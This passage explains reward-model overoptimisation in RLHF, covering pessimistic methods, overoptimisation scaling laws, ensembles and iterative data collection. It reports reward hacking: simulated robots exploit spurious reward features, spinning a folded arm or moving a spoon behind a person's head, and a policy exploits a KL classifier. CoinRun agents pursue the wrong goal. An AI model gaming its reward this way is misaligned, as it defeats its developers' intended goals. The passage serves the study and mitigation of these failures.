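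In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism also needs less coverage. Maximising the estimated reward is safe only if the data cover every policy, while a pessimistic method can match any single policy that the data cover well. However, it cannot discover that a behaviour rare in the data is better.

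This is difficult to apply to language models because almost every response is unique, leaving few repeats to count. *Iterative Data Smoothing* adds that the proof requires bounded rewards, which neural networks may not produce. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then trains a policy on it without a further penalty. Its guarantee assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward exactly and that the data cover some good policy.

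### Accurate rewards that produce failing robots

A real reward model's errors are rarely confined to one kind of response. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to study rewards that had learned spurious correlations. They generated the comparisons from the known true reward for each task. The behaviour compared came from an expert policy that took between 0% and 100% of its actions at random.

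For each task in the table, a reward was trained on 52,326 comparisons, and a policy was then trained on that reward. Test accuracy is the reward's ranking accuracy on new pairs from the same kind of behaviour as the training comparisons.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
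| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so the failures were not due to reinforcement learning failing to optimise the reward. On the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

The true reward in the reaching task depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received irrelevant inputs, including joint angles and speeds. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward. The new policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than any training example, so this weak correlation dominated the predicted reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy.

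Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model's error involved a relevant one. In almost all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance becomes negative behind the head, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth to get a higher reward.

Missing inputs also caused failures. In one version of the feeding task, a policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3% of trials. When Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy that lacked the same information but was trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99.0% of trials.

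Test accuracy predicted these failures poorly. Some learned rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. A larger network was slightly closer than a smaller one on the training behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the behaviour that policy training produced (0.707 against 0.598).

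The running robot Half-Cheetah was an exception. Rewards trained on its two larger datasets scored the good policy about as high as the learned one, or higher. The true reward for Half-Cheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward of a language model changes as it moves away from the old policy. Asking people to score so many responses would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

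They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance from the old policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With invented best-of-n values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses to choose from and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

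Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

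The true reward can fall only if its relation to the learned reward changes as the policy is trained. Random errors alone would not make it fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses that score one point higher then raises the true reward by half a point on average, so the policy improves less than its score suggests but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data but stop being better once they are far longer than any answer in it.

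Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data do not show which formula is better.

### How far a given amount of data allows

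Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ allow a gain over the old policy of at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 4.5. Developers should therefore let the policy move further as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount.

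Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, $\ln M$ for 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ for only 57.1%. When the labels were noisy, $\ln M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the larger reward models. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

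Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, sometimes wrongly.

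### Ensembles and averaged reward models

Comparing the scores of several reward models can reveal errors in individual models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. Suppose five reward models give the invented response from the first example scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Their average is 0.36, well below the 1.0 for a correct response with an explanation. A more cautious developer could use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement.

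As with averaged classifiers, this works only if the models make different errors. Averaging five models reduces the variance of the error to 20% of a single model's if the errors are independent, but only to 84% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share errors. If responses with citations usually won, all five may score fake citations highly, and their agreement would make those scores seem reliable. According to the title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

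WARM (weight-averaged reward models), by Ramé and colleagues, combines the reward models into one network, much as their earlier method DiWA did with classifiers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists it among the techniques for reducing overoptimisation. WARM takes less compute to run than an ensemble but, like DiWA, is unlikely to remove an error that all the models share.

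### Collecting new comparisons during training

Ensembles and penalties work with the old data. Developers can also collect new data by asking people to compare responses from the new policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this as a loop in which each round trains the reward model on the comparisons so far, updates the policy and samples new pairs of responses from it. If the policy in the first example had begun to invent its answers, the new samples would include many invented answers, and training the reward model on people's comparisons of them would lower their reward.

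Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 10$, a single round gives 0.8 and four rounds give 6.3. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

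Tien and colleagues tried the loop on their robots and found no such improvement. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration. Each round trained the policy only briefly, so longer training might have worked better. New comparisons also cannot supply inputs the reward model lacks, such as the hidden information about the food.

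They had no success with a penalty either. They trained a classifier in advance to distinguish the training behaviour from the new policy's and used it to estimate the KL divergence, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the classifier too. The classifier stayed fixed during policy training, so it was another learned function operating outside its training data. For a language model, developers can avoid this problem by calculating the divergence from the two policies' own probabilities.

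### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

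The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, not for reaching the end of the level, but during training it always did both together. The reward was correct, so the spurious correlation affected the policy directly. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

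More varied training levels solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each level during training. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the other 80%.
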